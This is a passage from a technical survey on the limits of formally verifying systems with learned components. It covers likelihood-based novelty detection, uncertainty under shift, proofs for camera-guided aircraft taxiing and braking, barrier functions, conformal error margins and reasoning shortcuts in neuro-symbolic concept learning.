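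Bomatter and colleagues' tests on altered photographs fit this pattern. Likelihood detected added noise every time (1.00) but scored only 0.20 on blurred images, 0.19 on low-contrast images and 0.33 on fog, a hazard a self-driving car would need to notice.

Another explanation is that high density does not imply high probability. A standard normal distribution over 3,072 numbers has its highest density at the centre, about $e^{1536}$ times the density of a typical draw. Yet virtually every draw lies about 55 units from the centre, because there is so much more space at that distance. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore suggested rejecting inputs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. In the table, this helps with house numbers but scores below chance on faces, whose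 likelihoods overlap with those of CIFAR-10. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) similarly argues that simple images can have a high density while the region around them holds almost no probability.

Even a perfect density model can't guarantee that unusual inputs are detected, because density depends on the choice of coordinates (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020, *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*). A standard normal *z* has a density of 0.399 at 0 and 0.0001 at 4, so 4 looks unusual. If we replace each value with its percentile, expressed from 0 to 1, the distribution becomes uniform and the density is 1 everywhere. The information is the same, but no value looks more unusual than another. People therefore have to decide what counts as unusual before they can use density to detect it.

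The noise test in the table relies on such a decision. A flow can run backwards, which turns an image into 3,072 numbers that should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Bomatter and colleagues check whether the numbers have the right spread of values and whether they contain repeating patterns. The false alarm rate can be set using only familiar images, and they prove that it then holds. Missed detections matter more for safety, but their rate has no such guarantee because it depends on what the unfamiliar images are like.

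(Probabilistic circuits don't avoid the problem. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treats a single likelihood as unreliable and uses the likelihoods at every node of the circuit, but it judges batches of inputs rather than one at a time.)

### Uncertainty estimates under shift

The ensemble in the table tests whether an estimate of the network's uncertainty does any better. Bomatter and colleagues trained five flows from different starting points and lowered an image's score when the five disagreed about it. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, this raised the detection score from 0.105 to 0.332, which is still worse than guessing. For flows trained on house numbers, it made detection worse than with a single model. One likely reason is that separately trained networks share the bias toward simple images, so they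 agree even when they are all wrong.

Classifiers are also poor at flagging unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 image classifiers using scores based on each one's uncertainty about the label. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. A language model that judged the relationship between two sentences with 96.3% accuracy accepted more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets. These scores measure uncertainty about which known label fits, so a classifier of cars and trucks can label a dog as a truck with high confidence.

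Random weights are supposed to help a network cope with unfamiliar data. Belcher and colleagues built their language, Borch, for models that have to do this, arguing that no training set covers every scenario, but their paper doesn't test it on such data. Li, Lu and colleagues tested the idea on a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks whose last layer had random weights. As the training data grew, the posterior narrowed and the classifier became no better at detecting unfamiliar images than an ordinary network. They conclude that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong tool for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because it vanishes with unlimited data while such inputs still exist.

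That conclusion holds when the training data settle every weight, but they needn't. Suppose a model computes

$$y = w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z+1) + w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) + w_3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)$$

where each weight has a standard normal prior, and there are unlimited data with *z* between −2 and −1 and between 1 and 2, but none in the gap. Adding *t* to $w_1$, subtracting 2*t* from $w_2$ and adding *t* to $w_3$ leaves *y* unchanged wherever there are data. At *z* = 0, it changes *y* by *t*. The exact posterior therefore stays uncertain in the gap, with a standard deviation of 0.41 at *z* = 0, however much data arrives.

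A guide that treats the weights as independent loses this. Its variance for *y* is

$$\sum_i s_i^2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z - c_i)^2$$

where $s_i$ is the spread of weight *i* and $c_i$ is the point at which its neuron switches on. Every term is a convex function of *z*, and so is the sum, which means that the variance at a point between two others can't exceed the larger of theirs. If the guide is confident at both edges of the gap, it has to be confident in the middle. Here the data force all three spreads towards zero, and the uncertainty at *z* = 0 vanishes with them.

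The exact posterior can also be overconfident outside the training data, because it can only be uncertain about possibilities that its prior includes. Below −1, all three neurons are off, so *y* is 0 for every setting of the weights. Above 2, no neuron can bend the line further, and the data between 1 and 2 have already fixed it, so the posterior is certain that the line continues.

Conformal prediction needs no prior, but its coverage can fall sharply when conditions change. Suppose a network's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, so the 95% margin is 1.96. If conditions change and the errors double in size, the same margin covers only 67% of cases. The user calculated the margin before the change, so it doesn't reflect the larger errors.

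### Handling the region without data

A guide that extrapolates badly mostly wastes computation, provided that some draws come from the prior and the model itself is sound. If a learned certificate extrapolates badly, the solver detects the error. There is no such check for a network in the likelihood or prior, or for a learned circuit.

One response is to make the model return to a wide prior away from its data, as a Gaussian process does. Radial basis function networks, whose scores are weighted sums of bumps centred on the training examples, do this too. Hein and colleagues prove that such a classifier gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from every example, and they give a formula for the distance needed. With ten classes, bumps of the form $e^{-d^2}$ at distance *d*, and a total weight difference of at most 100 between any two classes, every probability is between 9% and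 11% once the input is 2.64 units from all the training examples.

Hein and colleagues had no such theorem for ordinary neural networks, so they trained ReLU networks to give equal probabilities on noise images. This also lowered confidence on unrelated datasets, but it gives no guarantee for other inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues found that a similar method, which trains on real images from other datasets, reduced a classifier's accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images.

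In the two-neuron program, we could replace the network's output with a draw from a standard normal distribution whenever *z* is more than 2 from zero. This happens 4.6% of the time, and 6.7% of those draws exceed 1.5, so the certified risk rises from zero to 0.3%. That figure is only as accurate as the prior, and the method also needs a measure of distance that matches what people mean by unfamiliar. The method fits the view that a network may stay in a program if it reports its uncertainty, and a verifier can handle the switch between the two distributions fairly easily.

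A program can instead extrapolate with a hand-written physics formula. With a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 29 metres to stop, and at 40 it needs about 116, because the distance grows with the square of the speed. A ReLU network that fitted the data exactly up to 20 and then continued in a straight line would predict 87 metres at 40. If the program contains the formula and the network only supplies a correction, limited by the code to 5 metres either way, the network's extrapolation can't add more than 5 metres of error. The approach assumes that the formula still applies at 40 metres per second, which may not be true if the brakes overheat. An engineer can read the formula and raise that objection, so this approach best meets the demand for readable models. It also suits those who rely on bounded outputs, because a limited correction is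 easy to bound.

In the gated flows of Silvestri and colleagues, training can switch off lines of a hand-written program. It sets each gate once for all inputs, using data from inside the training support. If a physical law fits ordinary conditions slightly worse than the network does, training can switch the law off everywhere, including in the rare conditions where it was needed most.

With a run-time monitor, the proof covers only a tested region, and software switches to a fallback, such as stopping the car, when an input falls outside it. This works well when the region is a range of something a sensor measures directly, such as speeds up to 20 metres per second. A learned monitor is much weaker. If inputs leave the tested region on one trip in 100 and the monitor detects 95% of those cases, one trip in 2,000 still leaves the region undetected. The system also needs a safe fallback,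 which an aircraft in flight may not have.

Monitoring is especially hard for a decoder, because the proof covers a range of *z* but the monitor receives only an image. An encoder has to infer *z* from that image. The encoder is also a network that can be unreliable outside its training data, so it may assign an ordinary *z* to an unfamiliar image. Monitors could help any of the five views, but mainly the one that relies on bounded outputs, since its proofs already specify the region they cover.

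The most cautious approach is for the verifier to assume the worst wherever there is no data. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for something close to this in their definition of a guaranteed safe system. Its world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of allowing too many possibilities. For the two-neuron program with data only between −2 and 2, the certified risk becomes the probability of falling outside that range, 4.6%. To certify a risk of one in a million, the data would have to extend from −4.89 to 4.89.

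Making it very unlikely that a new input falls outside the range of the training data takes a lot of data. After *n* independent observations of a single quantity, the chance that the next one falls outside the range seen so far is 2/(*n* + 1), so reaching one in a million takes about two million observations. With twenty independent quantities, it takes about forty million to reach the same chance that any of them falls outside its range, and even then most combinations of ordinary values would have no data nearby. Getting a smaller bound from less data requires an assumption about the region outside the data, such as a physical law.

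The probability of the region is also an assumption, since it comes from the prior. If conditions change so that the mean of *z* moves from 0 to 1, the chance of a value outside −2 to 2 rises from 4.6% to 16%. A proof that allows for this has to cover a set of priors as well as an unconstrained region. For means from −1 to 1, it can certify a bound of 16%.

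## Whether a proof about a learned model holds in the world

A learned model can also be wrong where it had plenty of data, in which case a proof about the model may not hold for the real system. Researchers have built complete safety arguments around learned models, mainly for vehicles and small robots. A few of these arguments extend to the real system because the network's error has a proven bound. The others apply only to the network.

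### An aircraft that steers by camera

The standard example is an aircraft taxiing down a runway at 5 metres per second. A camera on its wing sends pictures to a neural network, which estimates the distance *p* from the centreline in metres and the heading error θ in degrees. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle:

$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$$

An aircraft 5 metres to one side of the runway's centre and pointing straight ahead steers 3.7 degrees back towards the centre. Its motion follows simple known equations, but the camera makes verification difficult because nobody can write down the set of all images that look like a runway from a given position.

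Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a network that draws the images. (This is a different Katz from the one who proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard.) They worked in six steps:

1. They took 10,000 images from a flight simulator along one 200-metre stretch of runway, with random positions and headings, and shrank each to 8 by 16 grey pixels.
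2. They trained a conditional generative adversarial network. Its generator draws an image from *p*, θ and two random numbers, while a second network tries to tell drawn images from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it. The random numbers stand for whatever else changes the picture, such as where the painted dashes fall.
3. They trained a smaller ReLU network, with four layers of 256 neurons, to copy the generator, because verification tools handle such networks better.
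4. They fed the small generator's images straight into the controller. The joined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels.
5. They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and used bound propagation, with branch and bound, to find the lowest and highest steering angle in each cell for any values of the random numbers.
6. From those steering ranges and the equations of motion, they worked out which cells the aircraft could move to next from each cell.

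The proof that the aircraft stays on the runway starts by marking every cell more than 10 metres from the centreline as a failure. It then marks every cell from which the aircraft could reach a marked cell, and repeats this step until no new cells are marked. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell stays on the runway however long it taxis. When the heading error is reasonably small, every position on the runway is in an unmarked cell.

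In the marked cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards. Katz and colleagues think it probably runs off from there, because it has too little time to turn. But the method hasn't proved this, since using cells overestimates where the aircraft can go.

They also proved that the aircraft approaches the runway's centreline. If it starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error of at most 10 degrees, the set of cells it could be in shrinks for 16 seconds and then stays the same, covering a small region around the centreline.

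The proof lets the two random numbers take any values at every step, so it doesn't depend on how likely each image is. In this it resembles the sets of allowed pedestrian behaviour that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. But it covers only images that the generator can draw. The generator has four inputs, so its images form at most a four-dimensional surface in the 128-dimensional space of pixel values, and a real image will almost never lie exactly on that surface.

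Katz and colleagues therefore measured how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could produce for the same position. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel from white to black. The measurements showed that an alternative generator left out large parts of the painted dashes, though a proof about that generator could have been just as valid mathematically. For the generator they chose, the worst mismatch was a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line.

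The measure is limited to the training images, which all come from a simulator and one stretch of runway, and a distance in pixels doesn't show how much the steering would change. Katz and colleagues narrowed the range of each random number from ±1 to ±0.8 after their first verification results showed that the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of the range. This barely changed the distances, but it removed 36% of the combinations of random numbers that the generator had trained on.

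### Tighter proofs about generated images

Much of the later work has tried to make these proofs less pessimistic. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) identified two sources of looseness in the original method.

One is that it bounds the steering and the motion separately. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline with a heading error of up to 1 degree either way, and the network's estimates are exact. The steering angle is then between −0.44 and 0.44 degrees. At this speed, one degree of steering turns the aircraft by about one degree per second, so adding the two ranges gives a heading error of up to 1.44 degrees after a second. But an aircraft that is 1 degree off steers 0.44 degrees in the opposite direction, so the true limit is 0.56 degrees. Cai and colleagues joined the equations of motion to the two networks so that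 the verifier accounts for how steering depends on heading.

The original method also rounds the result outwards to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues chained two steps of the whole loop into one larger network, so the verifier rounds half as often. The region where the aircraft finally settles shrank from 661 cells with the original method to 383 with the joined equations and 240 with two chained steps. On a grid with cells twice as large in each direction, only the two-step version could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. On the original grid, the two-step version took 3,955 machine-hours, compared with 51 for a single step.

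They also verified a car that must brake behind a stationary vehicle, using images of 32 by 32 pixels. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. Simulations starting in 3,463 of these cells ended in collisions. With three chained steps, the verifier proved 2,669 cells safe, which left 3,868 undecided. With one step it proved none, even for a car barely moving and almost 60 metres away. The cells are 0.6 metres long and the controller acts 20 times a second. Rounding to whole cells lets a car moving at under 0.3 metres per second advance a full cell at each step, which is equivalent to 12 metres per second.

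Slowing the controller to 5 runs a second made it much easier to verify, with only 3.5% of the cells left undecided. It also made the controller slightly worse, as the simulations found 4.4% more unsafe cells.

How much these proofs cover depends on the range they allow for the generator's random inputs. The car's generator takes four, each drawn from a standard normal distribution during training, but the proof limits each to ±0.01. A standard normal number falls in that range 0.8% of the time, and all four do about four times in a billion. The proof therefore covers practically one image for each distance and excludes nearly all the variation that the generator learned.

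Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove the random numbers. They argue that the numbers have no physical meaning, so a verifier has to allow a wide range of them and includes images that the camera never produces. Their network draws one image for each state. They train it mainly to reproduce the pixels that affect the controller, and to make the controller act as it would on the real image. In simulated braking and three simple control tasks, the certified ranges for the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a conditional generator. This method suits a simulation in which each state has exactly one image. On a road, the same distance looks different at noon and at dusk, and the proof would cover only one appearance.

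*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the variation but represents it with physical quantities, such as lighting, as extra inputs to the network. Each input has a stated range, so readers can see which conditions the proof covers. The network reproduced unseen images more faithfully than earlier generators with up to 130 times as many weights.

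Akinwande and colleagues' verification procedure first looks for crashes by simulation, then applies several kinds of proof to the remaining cells. It settled every cell of the grey-image braking system, including the 38% that Cai and colleagues had left undecided, and over 80% of the cells of a colour version. Akinwande and colleagues write that nobody had reported verification results for the colour version, but Cai and colleagues had reported some, apparently for a controller acting 10 times a second, with 7.8% of cells undecided. For taxiing, Akinwande and colleagues tested only the quality of the images.

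Settling every cell removes the looseness in the calculation, but the result still concerns drawn images. Akinwande and colleagues say that the guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the model is faithful. They cite evidence that failures found in learned world models also occur in real systems. This helps with testing, because an engineer can try a suspected failure on the real system. A safety proof instead needs every real failure to appear in the model.

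### Networks that predict the motion

In these examples the equations of motion are known and only the camera is learned. A network can also predict the motion itself, as in the Deep Markov Model that Bingham and colleagues wrote in Pyro. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, consider models of the form

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k) + v_k$$

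where $x_k$ is the state at step *k*, *f* is a trained network and $v_k$ is normally distributed noise. They bound the chance of leaving a safe region with a stochastic barrier function. This is a function *B* of the state that works like the learned certificates for programs, so it is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. The difference is that its expected value may rise by up to β at each step from a safe state, and each step weakens the guarantee by that amount. If *B* is at most η in every starting state, the system stays safe for *N* steps with probability at least 1 − (η + β*N*).

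Suppose the state is a single number *x*, the safe range is −1 to 1, the system starts within 0.1 of zero, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose also that a verifier has proved that the network's output is never more than half as far from zero as its input. The function $B(x) = x^4$ is at most 0.0001 at the start and at least 1 outside the safe range. Its expected value after one step is at most

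$$\left(\tfrac{x}{2}\right)^4 + 6\left(\tfrac{x}{2}\right)^2 (0.1)^2 + 3\,(0.1)^4 = 0.0625\,x^4 + 0.015\,x^2 + 0.0003$$

This never exceeds $x^4$ by more than 0.00036, so β is 0.00036. The system stays safe for 10 steps with probability at least 0.996, and for 1,000 steps with probability at least 0.64. The true probability is almost exactly 1 in both cases, so the bound becomes very loose over long periods.

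For real networks, Mazouz and colleagues divide the safe region into pieces and use a version of CROWN to bound the network between two linear functions on each piece. An optimiser then searches for a polynomial *B* that minimises η + β*N*. When the guarantee falls below 95%, they add a controller that pushes the state towards the point where *B* is lowest. The table gives their results for the finest division they tried.

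| System | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Proved probability of staying safe | Minutes for this proof | Proved probability with added controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 × 64 | 0.995 | 0.4 | Not needed |
| Pendulum | 2 | 5 × 64 | 0.492 | 6 | 0.951 |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 2 × 128 | 0.331 | 225 | 0.997 |
| Wheeled robot in a lane | 4 | 2 × 256 | 0.384 | 401 | 0.951 |
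| Wheeled robot in a lane | 5 | 1 × 512 | 0 | 171 | 0.951 |
| Two-link pendulum | 6 | 1 × 512 | 0.088 | 26 | 0.951 |

The published table omits the number of steps, but its figures fit only a single step. For the five-layer pendulum network, β was 0.458, so the formula would guarantee at most 0.084 over two steps. The added controller helps much more than the table suggests, because it reduces β to about one in a million, and a thousand steps would then lower the guarantee by only 0.001.

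The guarantee applies to the trained network plus its noise. For the wheeled robot, Mazouz and colleagues trained a network on data from a physics simulator, used it to train a controller, and then trained another network to imitate the first network and the controller together. The proof concerns that last network and does not bound how much it differs from the simulator, let alone from a real robot.

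The noise term doesn't cover such errors either. Noise is independent from step to step and partly cancels out, but a network's error at a given state has the same direction every time. Over 100 steps, independent errors of 0.01 typically add up to about 0.1, while a constant error of 0.01 adds up to 1.

### Proofs that carry over to the original system

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, train a small ReLU network as a simpler substitute for known equations. They alternate training and SMT solving, as for learned certificates, until the solver proves that the network and the equations never differ by more than a chosen limit *r* in the region of interest.

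They then verify a model in which the state changes at the rate

$$\dot{x} = \mathcal{N}(x) + d, \qquad \|d\| \leq r$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the network and *d* is a disturbance that can take any value up to *r* at any moment. The true rate of change equals the network's output plus an error no larger than *r*, so *d* can always equal that error. Every path of the original system is therefore also a possible path of the model, so if no path of the model reaches an unsafe state, no path of the original system does either.

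For example, suppose *x* lies between 0 and 1 and grows at the rate $x^2$. The network 0.5 ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(*x* − 0.5) differs from $x^2$ by at most 0.0625 in that range. If *x* starts at 0.5, the model with its disturbance allows *x* to reach at most 0.733 after half a unit of time, while the true value is 0.667. The proof shows that the original system is safe if the unsafe region starts at 0.75, but it fails if the region starts at 0.7, even though the original system is still safe.

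Abate and colleagues proved safety for all six of their test systems, using networks of 10 to 28 neurons. Flow\*, a tool that works on the equations directly, succeeded on only two, although it was about 165 times as fast on one of those. Flow\* can't handle functions that are infinitely steep at a point, as a square root is at zero, and some of the other systems contain such functions. Abate and colleagues' method is limited to systems with few variables, because the solver's work grows quickly with the number of variables and each combination of active neurons can add another region to analyse.

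A bad neural abstraction has a large *r*, which enlarges the set of possible paths, so this proof would probably fail. The earlier proofs by Katz and colleagues and Mazouz and colleagues could succeed even for a network that is badly wrong about the world.

The solver can certify *r* only because it has a formula for the original system. No such formula exists for a camera on a runway, but Mazouz and colleagues print one for the pendulum in their appendix. A solver could in principle have bounded the pendulum network's error if it also had a formula for the pendulum's controller. Even then, the proof would be about the equations, and people would still have to judge whether the equations describe the real machine. Dalrymple and colleagues want this kind of audit for a readable world model.

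### Estimating the gap from data

Engineers often know the real system only through recordings. Conformal prediction can then supply a margin like *r* that holds with a given probability. Each case is now a whole recorded trajectory, and its error is the largest gap between the network's prediction and the real system at any point along it. If a verifier proves that everything within the 95% margin of every predicted path is safe, the real system is safe with probability at least 95%. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) describes earlier work that widens a learned model's predictions in this way, and stresses that the resulting guarantees remain probabilistic.

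Stronger guarantees require far more data. With *n* recorded trajectories, this method can't certify a failure probability below 1/(*n* + 1), so certifying a limit of one in a million takes at least 999,999 trajectories. Recording them at one minute each would take almost two years.

Engineers can also calculate a separate margin for each time step and add up the failure probabilities, an option in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026). To keep the total at or below 5% over 100 steps, each step may fail at most 0.05% of the time, which requires at least 1,999 trajectories. The paper also uses a more efficient bound for whole trajectories.

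The 95% is an average over all the sets of recordings the engineers might have collected. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes this average from a guarantee about the one margin they have. With 19 trajectories, the largest gap is a valid 95% margin on average, but there is a 14% chance that their margin covers less than 90% of new trajectories. To be 95% confident that the largest gap covers at least 95% of new trajectories, the engineers need 59 recorded trajectories.

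All of this assumes that the new trajectories come from the same source as the recorded ones. A change of season can break that assumption, and so can a new controller that steers the system into states where the network is less accurate. A weighted form of conformal prediction can correct for such a change, but only if people know how much more or less likely the change makes each case.

Systems that use cameras can also be verified without generating images. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) considers networks that extract a few quantities from an image, such as a car's position in its lane, and uses conformal prediction to bound the errors in those quantities. A verifier can then combine these bounds with the known equations of motion. If the taxiing aircraft's network were wrong by at most 0.5 metres and 2 degrees,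 its steering angle would be off by at most 0.74 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 2 = 1.25 degrees, and the verifier would need to consider only that range.

The error margin has to come from real data. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) criticises earlier work for setting this margin by hand, which makes a formal guarantee impossible.

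### Errors that add up over time

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for what remains of a proof when the world model may be wrong. Suppose somebody has proved that a system meets its specification for *n* steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

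This is the probability that the model is right at every step. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, it is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37. For the braking car, which acts 20 times a second, 1,000 steps take 50 seconds.

In the version Cai and colleagues tested, the taxiing aircraft's controller acts once a second. With the same ε, the proof that the aircraft approaches the centreline within 16 seconds would still guarantee this with 98% probability, but over a ten-minute taxi the guarantee would fall to 55%. A proof that the aircraft never leaves the runway gives a weaker guarantee the longer the aircraft taxis.

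The rule can be too pessimistic, because it counts every model error as a failure and many errors are harmless. It can also be too optimistic if ε is only an average error rate for each step, because multiplying the probabilities requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. Average rates have to be added instead, and 1,000 steps at 0.001 add up to 1, which leaves no guarantee.

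To keep 99% of a guarantee over 1,000 steps, the model's chance of error per step, ε, has to be about 0.00001. Allowing a wider range of next states reduces ε but makes the specification harder to prove. Showing that ε is this small with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent steps without an error. Consecutive steps of one journey are far from independent because the light, the road and the camera hardly change between them, so 300,000 steps from a few long journeys would be much weaker evidence.

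## Whether learned variables mean what the specification says

A verifier can prove that a car never passes a red light only if the program has a variable that stands for a red light. Anyone can read the definition of a variable that a programmer wrote by hand. But when a network learns the variable, the programmer supplies only the name, and the variable may respond to something else. The car might then pass red lights even though the proof is correct.

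### Why data alone cannot fix the meaning

The standard normal prior of a variational autoencoder with *k* latent numbers has a density that depends only on the length of the vector *z*:

$$p(z) = (2\pi)^{-k/2}\, e^{-\|z\|^2/2}$$

A rotation *R* changes the direction of *z* but not its length, so *Rz* is also standard normal. Now take a decoder *g* and define a second decoder that undoes the rotation first, $g'(z) = g(R^{-1}z)$. The second model gives an image *x* the probability

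$$p'(x) = \int p\big(x \mid g(R^{-1}z)\big)\,p(z)\,dz = \int p\big(x \mid g(u)\big)\,p(Ru)\,du = \int p\big(x \mid g(u)\big)\,p(u)\,du = p(x)$$

The first step substitutes *z* = *Ru*, which preserves volume, and the second uses the equal lengths of *Ru* and *u*. Both models give every image the same probability, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The second decoder need not be larger, because multiplying the first layer's weights by $R^{-1}$ is enough to produce it.

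Suppose the first latent number measures how bright a red light is and the second how close the car in front is, each following a standard normal distribution. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the first number combines the two equally. If the specification requires the car to brake whenever the first number exceeds 1, a proof about the rotated model leaves out 47% of the cases in which the light's brightness exceeds 1. Both models give the same distribution over images, so a certified bound on a pixel is unaffected.

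Rotations are not the only transformations that keep the distribution standard normal. With two latent numbers, one can also turn each point around the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that if the prior makes two or more latent variables independent, infinitely many transformations mix every variable with every other and leave the distribution of the data unchanged.

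### What can fix the meaning

Labels can help. If there are two latent variables and the learned values can differ from the true ones only by a rotation, one image with known true values fixes the angle. But if the angle can vary with distance from the centre, that image fixes it only at its own distance. Labels therefore work best when combined with a limit on how complicated the learned variables can be.

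Side information about each image can replace labels. Suppose we know which images come from quiet roads and which from busy ones, and the model assumes that the two latent numbers are independent on both. Both numbers have a variance of 1 on quiet roads, but the second has a variance of 4 on busy roads. A 45-degree rotation would give the busy-road numbers a covariance of −1.5, which violates the independence assumption. The only changes the assumption still allows are swaps and changes of sign. Khemakhem and colleagues proved a similar result for neural decoders in 2020, under the condition that the side information changes the latent distribution in enough different ways.

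Restricting the decoder also works. If the code lets the first number affect only the traffic light's pixels and the second only the road's, any rotation that mixes the two violates the restriction.

### A network that swaps red lights and cars

The variables in a hand-written rule also have intended meanings. Suppose the rule is "brake for a red light or a car in front", and people have labelled each dashcam image only with whether to brake. A network that reports every red light as a car and every car as a red light makes the right decision on every image. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call this a reasoning shortcut, which they define as a distribution over concepts that fits the training data as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts.

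The certificate for the braking rule can't detect the swap either, because its formula treats red lights and cars in the same way. The swap matters once somebody reuses the network, for example in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. With the swapped network, the ambulance would ignore the car in front.

Marconato and colleagues also give a formula for the number of ways in which a network can fit the labels. Let *g* be the true concepts in an image, β(*g*) the label that the rule gives them, and α a mapping from true concepts to reported ones. Then the number is

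$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\big\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big\}$$

The two concepts in the braking rule can combine in four ways. The network must report "neither" correctly, because that is the only combination that lets the car go. The other three all lead to braking, so when one of them occurs, the network can report any of the three without changing the decision. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, of which 26 are shortcuts, even if the training data contain every combination.

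If people also label what an ambulance in an emergency should do, only four mappings fit. In all four, the variable for the car is right, and the variable for the red light can be wrong only when there is a car in front. If one network gets only the part of the image with the traffic light and another only the part with the road ahead, the correct mapping is the only one left. But somebody has to mark those regions in each image, and software that finds them automatically makes mistakes.

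*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a review by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), gives an example with handwritten digits. If a network sees only the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, there are 60 ways to read the four digits that fit both. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading. The review also says that labelling the products of the original pairs would be enough, but this isn't quite right, because swapping 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither the sums nor the products.

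For some rules, even complete data doesn't prevent shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as those of modular arithmetic. If the label is the sum of two numbers from 0 to 3, modulo 4, a network that swaps 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 always gets the label right, because it adds 2 to each number modulo 4. Swapping only 0 and 2 would produce wrong labels. The paper shows that ruling out single swaps is necessary but not sufficient for avoiding shortcuts. It also gives a procedure that checks whether a set of rules allows only the intended mapping.

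A more encouraging theorem in the review covers tasks in which the same network reads each of *k* inputs separately. If the label identifies the concept whenever all *k* inputs show the same one, then the concept error goes to zero as the label error does. Sums of digits meet this condition. But the bound on the concept error shrinks only as the *k*-th root of the label error. With two digits, a label error of 0.01% guarantees only that the concept error is at most on the order of 1%.

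### How well the remedies work

Nobody knows how often shortcuts occur in real applications, but researchers have found them in many benchmarks. In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues found them even with large, unbiased training sets. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, tested several kinds of network and concluded that learning high-quality concepts is far from solved. Their driving tasks use 20 yes-or-no concepts to choose among four actions. The concepts have 1,048,576 possible combinations and the actions have at most 16, so many concept combinations must share a label, even after we exclude impossible ones such as a light that is both red and green.

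The table summarises the results that Marconato and colleagues collected in the August 2026 version of the review. "Worked" means that the remedy removed every shortcut.

| Remedy | Needs extra labels | Sums of digits | Geometric shapes | Real driving images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts directly | Yes | Worked | Worked | Failed |
| Label a few typical examples of each concept | Yes | Worked | Worked | Failed |
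| Train on several tasks at once | Yes | Worked | Untested | Untested |
| Make the network reconstruct its input | No | Worked | Untested | Untested |
| Infer likely concepts from the label | No | Worked | Untested | Failed |
| Spread predictions across all concepts | No | Untested | Untested | Failed |
| Process each object separately | No | Untested | Failed | Untested |

All four remedies that researchers tried on real driving images failed. Even with direct labels, a flexible network can fit every labelled combination of concepts and still get the unlabelled ones wrong. Requiring a network to reconstruct its input images prevents it from merging two concepts, because it couldn't then draw both, but it can still swap two concepts and reconstruct every image.

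Two methods from 2026 look promising but don't yet change this situation. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) ties each network output to exactly one logical statement, which significantly reduced shortcuts on variants of the digit task. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled example of each concept to choose among the mappings that fit the labels. One example should be enough to rule out a clean swap if the network generalises from it to other images of the same concept.

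Another approach leaves some shortcuts in place but tries to make the model uncertain about the concepts they affect. The method in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) trains several networks and rewards them for learning different concepts. If some networks swap red lights and cars and others don't, their average is uncertain about both, while they still agree about green lights. In an ordinary ensemble, all the networks may learn the same shortcut. According to the review, five to ten networks are enough, and asking people to label the most uncertain concepts removes shortcuts with fewer labels.

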